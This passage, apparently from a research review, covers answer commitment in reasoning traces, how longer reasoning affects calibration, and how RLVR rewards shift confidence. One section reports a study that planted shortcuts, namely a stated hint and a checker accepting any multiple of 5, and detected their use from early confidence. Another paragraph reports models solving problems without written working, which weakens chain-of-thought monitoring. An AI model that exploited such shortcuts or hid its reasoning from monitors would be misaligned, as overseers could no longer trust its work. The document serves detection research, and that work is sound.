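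The evidence from competition mathematics is weaker. On the 2025 AIME, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 43.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 36.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On a larger set of hard problems, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 35.1% on a single attempt, up from 32.2%.

### Detecting planted shortcuts

Early confidence could also show that a model got its answer from somewhere other than its working. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted shortcuts in mathematics problems so they would know which attempts had used one. In one experiment, the prompt gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In another, they trained a model on problems whose index number was the answer. In a third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any multiple of 5. They counted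 an attempt as using a shortcut if it passed only while the hint or the fault was in place.

The score is the area under the trajectory of confidence readings taken after every step, which is larger when the model becomes confident early. The table gives the AUROC for separating shortcuts from honest attempts by a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible ways to begin its answer, and low entropy counts as high confidence.

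| Reading | Stated hint | Hidden hint | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Agreement among forced answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Entropy at the start of the answer | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The 0.10 result occurred because the model trained with the faulty checker settled early on a multiple of 5 that was usually wrong, so the probability of the correct answer stayed low in those attempts. Agreement among forced answers does not depend on which answer is correct, and it detected these attempts easily. Verbalized confidence performed worse than chance in two of the three experiments.

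Honest attempts at easy problems would also show early confidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only challenging problems, so the contrast is sharper than a user would see on a mix of easy and hard ones. An alarm that triggers on early confidence would therefore need to estimate how hard the problem is for the model.

### From recall questions to hard mathematics

Boppana and colleagues directly compared easy and hard questions using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted each model's final choice from prefixes of its reasoning in three ways: with a probe, forced answers, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that was given only the text and could reply that no answer was apparent yet.

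On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Answers to the recall questions were also easier to predict early in larger models, presumably because those models know more of the answers without working them out.

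In 215 of 522 recall traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and never dropped below that level. Steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about the model's internal state, but they also appear when the probe's confidence stays high. Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the probe's reading did not consistently come before or after reconsiderations in the text.

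Hard mathematics is probably closer to the science questions. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a model is unlikely to recall or guess, so commitment should be low at the start. The model could still commit to an answer long before the trace ends. Average curves like those of Boppana and colleagues can't show how sudden that change is. If commitment jumped from 0 to 1 in a single sentence of every trace, and the jump were equally likely to come anywhere, the average would be a straight line.

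In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut individual reasoning traces after every sentence and made the model answer at each point. The traces included attempts at MATH and AIME 2025 problems. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence jumped in most of these traces. Across four benchmarks, the jump came 13% to 23% of the way through for Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. In some traces, the model was highly confident in a different answer before the jump, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others.

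Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly with no working, and every trace where confidence rose by less than 0.5. Their results therefore don't show how often a model has its answer before it starts. They do suggest that, on problems where working matters, models usually find the answer partway through and then keep writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that a precise answer became readable only near the end of the reasoning, and that earlier signals carried only a rough gist. When an answer becomes readable evidently depends on the model, the task and the method used to read it.

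The timing may also change with newer models, which can solve harder problems with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The institute's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written working improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture.

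### The final answer or the next one mentioned

When a probe recovers an answer from the middle of a trace, the model may not have decided on that answer. Just before a model writes "210", its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it, even if the model is about to reject that number. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

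On an artificial logic task, probes read the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. They identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% and 24.0%. A probe for the final answer became accurate only just before the model wrote it, rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

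Han and colleagues also tried to replicate Boppana and colleagues' early predictions on MMLU-Redux, using a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe predicted the final answer letter correctly 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always choosing the most common letter. This is weak evidence against the original result, because their probe saw only the last 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe pooled the whole prefix. The model was also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and Boppana and colleagues had found answers harder to predict early in smaller models. One of the experiment's control tests also failed, so Han and colleagues exclude the experiment from their main claim.

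They then found a strong counterexample in Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions. A probe that pooled the whole prefix predicted the model's final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points above a simple baseline, compared with 23 points above it for the next option mentioned. Accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above the baseline before the model had mentioned any option. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe predicted that wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, which shows that it was detecting commitment rather than correctness.

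The two results differ in model, task, positions and probe, and an attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed because some of the probes did not train. The finding that answers to easy questions can be decoded early therefore still stands despite the criticism, at least for one model. But a probe's success at a single position shows that the model has committed to an answer only if the researcher has also checked what the model was about to write. Forced answers avoid this problem because the model itself produces the answer.

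### One answer, stated many times

Cheng and colleagues counted the intermediate answers in about 9,400 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of the traces, depending on the model, every intermediate answer was the same. In these traces, the model stated the answer five to nine times on average before it stopped. Only 3% to 4% of all traces contained three or more different answers.

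These figures pool five benchmarks. AIME 2026, with 30 problems and four attempts at each, accounts for at most 120 of the roughly 3,000 attempts per model. The rest are on school arithmetic, other mathematics problems, science questions and general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also dropped attempts that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which tend to be on the hardest problems. So the share of attempts with a single answer could well be lower on competition mathematics.

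Models' stated confidence only weakly predicts when they stop, which suggests that they don't simply keep checking until their confidence is high. The correlation mentioned earlier, 0.15 across all traces, rises only to 0.22 when answers are compared within the same trace, where the maximum possible is 0.57. In some traces, the model finally remarks on how long it has spent and settles for the answer it has.

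Cheng and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states for answers it had rated highly and for answers it had given low ratings, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the hidden states at an intermediate answer made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But", by 22 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. Subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely. When they kept adding the difference after an intermediate answer in mid-trace, the rest of the trace was about 1,300 tokens shorter on average and contained four fewer statements of the answer. Subtracting it added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five statements.

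So something related to confidence can control whether a model reconsiders, but it is less clear whether it normally does. In the two models trained with RLVR, the hidden state's position along this confidence direction predicted stopping fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the third, which had learned from another model's traces, there was no correlation. Cheng and colleagues point out that an intervention can change behaviour through a mechanism the model seldom uses by itself.

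### Wasted tokens or useful checks

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what eight reasoning models gain from checking their work after first stating an answer, using five mathematics benchmarks, including two years of the AIME. More than 90% of the passages between one intermediate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first intermediate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

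A check that rarely changes the answer can still be worth making. If first answers are right 95% of the time, even a perfect checker will change only one in twenty. The share of wrong first answers that checking corrects is more informative. If 70% of first answers are right and checking raises accuracy to 73%, it has removed a tenth of the errors. That is a small gain for a third of the tokens, but it may be worthwhile to someone who needs the right answer. Many of the passages that changed nothing also restated a wrong answer, which means the check missed an error.

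Models also do more of this checking where it is least useful. Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers on the easier benchmarks than on the AIME, where first answers are more often wrong.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the jump in confidence affects the answer. On AIME 2025 traces by gpt-oss-20b, they altered some of the numbers by up to 5 and then forced the model to answer. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, the model still gave its original answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed a fifth of those before it. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because the model could still see the intact working that had led to the answer when only the later text was altered. When they altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, so the model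 had no unaltered copy to use.

When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers a model wrote after settling on an answer, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The later text must therefore have some influence on the answer, and a real check that found a discrepancy could plausibly change it too. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating this text as useless, since their method measures only its effect on a forced answer.

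Checking also seems useful as training material. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut after either the first or the sixth intermediate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longer traces gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shorter ones, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks expose a model to several routes to the same result.

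Cutting the checks from a model in use lowers accuracy more on some problems than on others. Kang and colleagues designed a rule that stops the model after a few plausible answers, which saved 24.5% of the tokens across the five benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 2.9%. When Cheng and colleagues raised internal confidence slightly from the first token onward, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The accuracy of one model, Olmo 3, fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, a loss of six correct answers in 120 attempts, but by less than a point on school arithmetic. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before raising its confidence recovered four of those six answers.

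## Whether longer reasoning improves or worsens calibration

Longer reasoning can improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. Published results conflict on whether it also makes a model's confidence more trustworthy, partly because researchers use "more reasoning" to describe four different comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs | Why the result is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
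| Reasoning models and ordinary models | Training, and usually the length of the working | Training may change accuracy and the way a model reports confidence |
| Before and after one solution | What the model has written when the question comes | The model judges its prospects first and a finished answer later |
| Large and small budgets for one model | The amount of working | The answers change too, so accuracy changes |
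| Long and short traces | Nothing that the researcher controls | Harder problems produce longer traces |

Confidence and calibration can also change separately, because calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 50% of the time after short reasoning, but reports 90% and is right 75% of the time after longer reasoning. The longer reasoning has made it more confident and also halved its expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.30 to 0.15.

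### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model had to solve the question, think about how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence ranges. The questions came from two factual trivia datasets and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. In 33 of the 36 pairings of a reasoning model with a dataset, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

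The true count is probably a little lower. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, which suggests a copying error. Excluding one of the two models makes the count 27 of 30. The suspected error also affects the study's cleanest comparison, which is between Qwen3 with and without long reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so training could not explain a difference between them.

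Yoon and colleagues included trivia questions because long reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. On one trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy can't explain these improvements, because GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for its counterpart.

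The mathematics results are less clear. Reasoning models usually solve more of these problems, which alone improves the Brier score, so AUROC is the better guide. It rose in ten of the twelve mathematics pairings, usually by less than 0.1. It fell in both GLM-Z1 pairings, from 0.681 to 0.633 on SuperGPQA and from 0.794 to 0.783 on MMLU-Pro. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tends to report 95% confidence when its answer is among the options, and 85% when it isn't and the model picks the nearest one. They call this an unearned advantage, but a missing option is real evidence of a mistake, and the reasoning models saw the same options. Problems without options, such as those from the AIME, would not provide this cue.

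To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again from the edited versions. GPT-4.1 made most of the edits. These are the results for TriviaQA, one of the trivia sets:

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
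| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No working | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened calibration the most, although accuracy stayed the same. The remaining text contained only support for the final answer, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) after reading it was no better than with no working. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, because it then almost always reported 95% or 65%, and the 65% answers were usually wrong. Explicit thinking about confidence made little difference.

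Yoon and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence after each tenth of the trace. Calibration improved steadily for the reasoning models on most measures, while the ordinary models showed no consistent trend. When ordinary models saw three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning in the prompt, their calibration improved. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the ordinary GLM model fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

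All these follow-up tests used trivia, so they don't show whether exploration helps more in mathematics. It might, because a model that has counted 210 cases can count them again by a different method, and a second count is much stronger evidence than a second attempt at recall. A model recalling who founded an Athenian council can only weigh one name against another.

### Before and after solving

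Asking a model for its confidence before and after it solves a problem avoids most of the difficulties of comparing different models. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked two commercial models and five open ones for the chance that they would solve a problem, had them solve it, and then asked for the chance that their answer was correct. Each model always chose its most probable token, so it gave one answer per problem, and both estimates concern that answer. Accuracy is therefore the same for both estimates, and any change in ECE must come from the confidence.

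These are the results for mathematics:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Average of five open models | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Both measures improved for all seven models. Claude's confidence before attempting a problem did not predict whether it would succeed, but its confidence afterwards indicated fairly well whether it had.

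Kale reports that mathematics gained more than factual recall or logic, but this result depends mostly on Claude's jump in AUROC. For the five open models, AUROC rose less in mathematics (about 0.03) than in factual recall (about 0.05), and ECE also fell slightly more in factual recall.

The size of the errors depends partly on how Kale chose the problems. Neither right nor wrong answers could make up more than 65% of any sample, so the samples from easy benchmarks such as GSM8K include many more failures than a user would meet. This makes an overconfident model look worse, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the two readings, since both cover the same problems.

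*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) gives results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on different datasets, with 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. On the mathematics questions, asking for confidence afterwards again worked better, lowering Claude's Brier score from 0.231 to 0.140 and GPT-5.4's from 0.366 to 0.330.

On logic, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286 after solving, while Claude's rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Claude's answers were the same at both times, so the likely reason is greater overconfidence. Kale concludes that reasoning can sometimes produce false certainty.

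These two papers are not two independent tests. Of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures that each reports for the commercial models, 22 agree to two decimal places, including every figure for mathematics, even though the papers name different datasets. One of the two figures that differ is Claude's ECE on logic after solving. The July paper reports it as 0.27, which would mean that Claude's calibration improved. Both papers report a fall in AUROC, so the claim that solving made Claude worse at ranking its logic answers is better supported than the claim that it made Claude more overconfident.

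Kale and a collaborator also examined 200 incorrect answers, which two annotators sorted by type of mistake. The model's average confidence was generally lower after answering than before. For answers that relied on invented facts or theorems, it fell from 84% to 76%. This change was in the right direction, but both figures are far too high for wrong answers.

The October experiments capped each response at 450 tokens, which is short even for a routine competition problem. They show how a model's confidence changes when it writes a brief solution, but not when it spends thousands of tokens checking its work and changing methods.

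### Large and small budgets for one model

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) directly controlled how long a model reasoned. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model whose traces Yoon and colleagues edited, a budget of between zero and 3,500 tokens. If the model stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and if it reached the limit, they cut it off. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

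With no working, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. These figures imply an average confidence of about 89%, so the model was still overconfident by roughly 26 points, even though it had become much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

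On factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with a budget of 200 tokens, though accuracy barely changed. On the 134 mathematics questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.73, and continued to improve up to 3,500 tokens. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain much of the mathematics result. Most of these questions came from either GSM8K or the AIME, so a model could get a high AUROC just by reporting less confidence on the harder AIME problems.

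Podolak and Verma then gave the trace alone to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict the final answer. They treated a more even spread of its predictions over the candidate answers as lower confidence. At about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones nearly as well as the original model's did, with an AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.851 for the original model. This fits the editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which confidence depended on the alternatives in the text.

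Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty that it could report without working. Their experiment shows that the text is enough to produce a good confidence reading, but it doesn't show that the text is the only source, and the two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.57. The prompt had also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence while it reasoned, which would have put more of the relevant information into the text. Some information about success exists before the working begins, and models don't report all of it. Kale found that probes on the hidden states of open models, read before any solution, predicted success in mathematics with an AUROC of 0.634, slightly above the 0.59 for stated confidence. The gap was larger for factual questions, where the probes scored 0.696 and stated confidence scored 0.61.

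Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. But when they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini with low, medium and high reasoning budgets, more reasoning improved calibration on average across their five benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5% between the low and high budgets. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by about 11.

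Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. With more reasoning, accuracy rose only slightly while ECE rose by much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This would be expected when a model can't recall a fact or work it out, because it can still generate reasons for its best guess, and those reasons make the guess look better without making it right more often. None of the five benchmarks is mathematical, but a problem beyond a model's ability could have the same effect.

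The kind of extra reasoning also mattered. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE, while telling the model to look for flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. Looking for flaws did not help every model, and it made Claude's calibration worse.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes a mechanism for overconfidence. A model settles on a hypothesis in its opening words, its later text is more likely to support that hypothesis than to contradict it, and the accumulated support raises its stated confidence. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning raises confidence without changing the chance that the answer is right.

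The experiment in the paper gives this little support. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to a request to try several approaches and check the work. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, so correctness was not fixed at the start. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 points when the model showed no working and by about 25 points when it showed the most. Average confidence, calculated from these figures, rose only from about 95% to 98%.

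The paper's main claim, that calibration was worst with brief reasoning, rests on ECE values that can't be right. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because sorting answers into bins can't remove that gap. But the paper gives an ECE of 0.015 for the largest reasoning budget, where the gap is 0.245. The paper also lists serious limitations. Only 42% of responses had a usable answer and confidence, and an unsure model may be more likely to give an unusable response. Each budget had around 40 to 50 valid responses, too few for the differences between budgets to be statistically reliable, and a larger model was tested only without reasoning.

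So in both studies that warn about overconfidence, confidence rose with more reasoning, but accuracy usually rose by more.

### Long and short traces

Sorting existing traces by length, instead of running an experiment, can confuse the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of harder problems. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems, reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. On hard problems, it writes 8,000 tokens, reports 85% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The short traces are calibrated and the long ones are overconfident by 25 points, so longer reasoning appears to worsen calibration.

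Now suppose someone stops the model after 1,000 tokens on the hard problems, when its stated confidence is 80% but its accuracy is only 20%, so it is overconfident by 60 points. The extra 7,000 tokens improved its calibration considerably, but only a comparison on the same problems can show this, because the longest traces are still the worst calibrated.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that longer traces had lower confidence on every measure tried, even among answers that were equally right or wrong. The paper links this to difficulty and cites earlier work that uses trace length as a warning sign. Length can work as a warning because it reflects the difficulty of the problem, so it can't show what effect longer reasoning has.

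### Why a wrong answer can look certain

Welch and colleagues tested models that read images as well as text. One benchmark was MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures. They compared an ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both with and without a request to think step by step, against a version trained to reason.

The table shows how well three confidence readings ranked the answers. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

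| Reading | No working | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Depending on how confidence is measured, results from the same model on the same questions can suggest that reasoning makes confidence uninformative, has mixed effects, or makes it much more informative. With reasoning, the probability of the answer went from a useful signal to no signal, while agreement among attempts went from the weakest of the three measures to by far the strongest.

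Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. As with token confidence, the working before an answer makes its tokens easy to predict. They found that the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate during the trace whether that answer was right or wrong. A rise alone would not be a fault, since they tracked the answer that each trace ended with, as studies of commitment do. But because the probability rose about as fast for wrong answers, it ended up containing little information about which answers were wrong.

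To test this explanation, they hid every mention of the final answer in the working and recomputed its probability. On a set of open-ended questions about pictures, this raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for answers without working. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The answers did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the confidence reading. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues saw a similar benefit from hiding the answer, but hiding random words made the ranking much worse, probably because it removed steps that the solution needed.

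A near-certain answer at the end of a trace is compatible with a good deal of doubt about the problem. The chance that a model gives an answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(answer | problem) = average over traces of P(answer | problem, trace).

Suppose six of ten traces on the counting problem arrive at 204 and four at 210, and at the end of each trace the model assigns 99% probability to its answer. The average probability for 204 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%. A reader who saw only one trace could not detect this uncertainty.

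### Why direct answers can have calibrated answer shares

The share of a model's attempts that end in its most common answer can serve as its confidence in that answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues studied this measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many responses to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and comparing the share of the largest group with how often its answer was correct.

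Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, are remarkably well calibrated when they answer questions directly. They also explain why this happens even though nobody trained the models to make the frequency of each answer match its accuracy.

Take a group of questions on which a base model gives its favourite answer 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. Suppose one multiplies the probability of the favourite answer by 2/3 and the probability of every other answer by 4. The favourite now has 60% and the others together have 40%, so the total is still 100%. Next-token training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real text, which here contains the correct answer. This loss rises by 0.41 on the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, because log(2/3) = −0.41.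 It falls by 1.39 on the other 40%, because log 4 = 1.39. The average change is

0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31.

The model would have predicted its training text better with the adjusted probabilities. In general, whenever answer share and accuracy disagree in this way, a simple adjustment of the answer probabilities lowers the loss. Training changes the model to lower the loss, so if this adjustment is easy for the model to make, a well-trained model should already have made it, and its answer shares should match its accuracy.

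The condition that the adjustment must be easy turns out to be the important part. A language model can't change the probability of a whole response at once, only the probability of the next token. Let w be the multiplier for a response, so w is 2/3 if it ends in the favourite answer and 4 if it does not. To produce the adjusted probabilities, the model has to change each token's probability as follows:

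new probability = old probability × (average w if this token comes next) / (average w at this point).

When the model answers directly, the first token usually determines the answer, and therefore which multiplier applies. If the model first writes a thousand tokens of working, it might open with "Let n be" or "We first count", and estimate that either opening leads to the favourite answer 90% of the time. The average of w is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1 for both openings, so the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. The decisive step may come much later, when the model omits the six bad cases, but identifying it as the step that leads to 210 would require correctly predicting how the solution turns out.

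Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will have calibrated answer shares when it can foresee the distribution of its answers before it responds. A model can do this when it answers a factual question directly, but generally not when it writes a long solution to a mathematics problem. In their experiments, calibration broke down as predicted when the models reasoned step by step. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which changes what the model is trained to do.

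### Why base models are underconfident in mathematics

The theory explains why calibration can fail when a model works through a problem, but it doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. In mathematics, base models tend to be underconfident, meaning that their most common answer is right more often than its share of their answers suggests.

The likely reason is that each attempt involves thousands of random token choices, any of which can introduce a mistake. Suppose 40% of attempts at a problem avoid mistakes and reach the right answer, while the other 60% go wrong in different ways, so that no wrong answer accounts for more than 10% of attempts. The most common answer is then correct, even though only 40% of attempts reach it.

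On some problems, many attempts make the same tempting mistake, and the most common answer is wrong. If this happens on a quarter of the problems where 40% of attempts give the most common answer, that answer is right 75% of the time, and the model's 40% confidence is 35 points too low. For the model to be calibrated at this level, the mistake would have to be the most common answer on 60% of these problems.

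Training a base model to predict text reduces its slips, because making fewer slips improves its predictions. But when the model reasons before answering, it can't simply shift probability from its scattered wrong answers to its most common answer, as it can when answering directly, because identifying the most common answer requires solving the problem several times. Training with rewards for correct answers also removes many of these slips, but it can make attempts agree on a wrong answer.

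This seems to conflict with the results of Welch and colleagues, in which step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of answer share for all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. The results differ because the models started with different levels of calibration. Welch and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, which were badly overconfident without step-by-step reasoning. For the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B model on MathVista, reasoning reduced the ECE of answer share from 0.242 to 0.135. The accuracy of the most common answer rose from 64% to 74%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, the average share hardly changed, going from 88% to 87%. When accuracy rises and answer share does not, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated, while a base model, which starts close to calibrated, becomes underconfident.

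On MathVista, agreement among attempts also became much better at ranking the answers, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the whole change. However, measuring agreement across ten attempts takes ten times as many tokens as a single attempt, and each attempt already uses many tokens when the reasoning is long.

### Where the studies agree

The findings conflict less than they first appear to when stated confidence and token probability are considered separately. Stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better after some reasoning than before any, as Yoon and colleagues, Podolak and Verma, and Kale all found, although Claude's results on logic are an exception. The probability of the answer's tokens usually becomes a worse guide to correctness as the model reasons, because it increasingly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning trace.

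Early reasoning also seems to help calibration more than later reasoning. Podolak and Verma saw most of the gain within a few hundred tokens, though the gains on mathematics continued for longer. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to traces that had already ended, calibration did not reliably improve. Mei and colleagues compared only budgets that included some reasoning, so they would have missed any gain from the first few hundred tokens. This may be why their results on SimpleQA differ so much from the trivia results of Yoon and colleagues, who started from no reasoning.

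Longer reasoning probably improves calibration on mathematics problems that a model can solve with enough work, because accuracy has room to rise and checks can expose mistakes. But the SimpleQA result suggests that confidence may rise without accuracy on problems the model cannot solve. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how long a strong reasoning model works on mathematics problems of known difficulty and reporting accuracy, confidence and AUROC at each length.

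### Too few errors to measure

The usual benchmarks can no longer provide that test for the best models, which by late 2026 solve nearly every problem in MATH and the AIME. If a model gets 29 of 30 AIME problems right, AUROC depends entirely on how its confidence in the one wrong answer compares with its confidence in the right ones. ECE is no more informative, because a model could bring it close to zero by always reporting 97% confidence.

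The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of problems, so a larger benchmark helps less than its size suggests. A model with 98% accuracy on 500 MATH problems makes only ten errors. If the true AUROC is 0.8, an estimate from ten errors could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, which is as large as most of the effects in this section. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, made just 28 errors on the 500 MATH problems that Xiang and colleagues used.

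The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Kale gave them only 450 tokens for each response. Developers could fill the gap by publishing calibration results on harder problems, which they seldom do. A useful test would need problems that the best models still get wrong fairly often and whose answers a program can check. It would also need enough problems to produce a hundred or more errors at every reasoning budget.

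## How rewarding correct answers pushes confidence toward zero or one

In RLVR, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so training on a problem directly changes the probability that an attempt ends in the right answer. Answer share, the fraction of many attempts that end in the same answer, moves with this probability. Token confidence changes as a side effect, because training makes a trace more likely by raising the probabilities of its tokens. Verbalized confidence has no effect on the reward, and ordinary RLVR doesn't require the model to state any.

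*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that nothing in the training objective lowers a model's confidence when it is wrong. Training makes wrong attempts less frequent, but a wrong answer earns a reward of 0 whether the model would have reported 55% or 99% confidence in it, so training doesn't directly lower the reported confidence.

### One right answer and one wrong answer

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times, often eight. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

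Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

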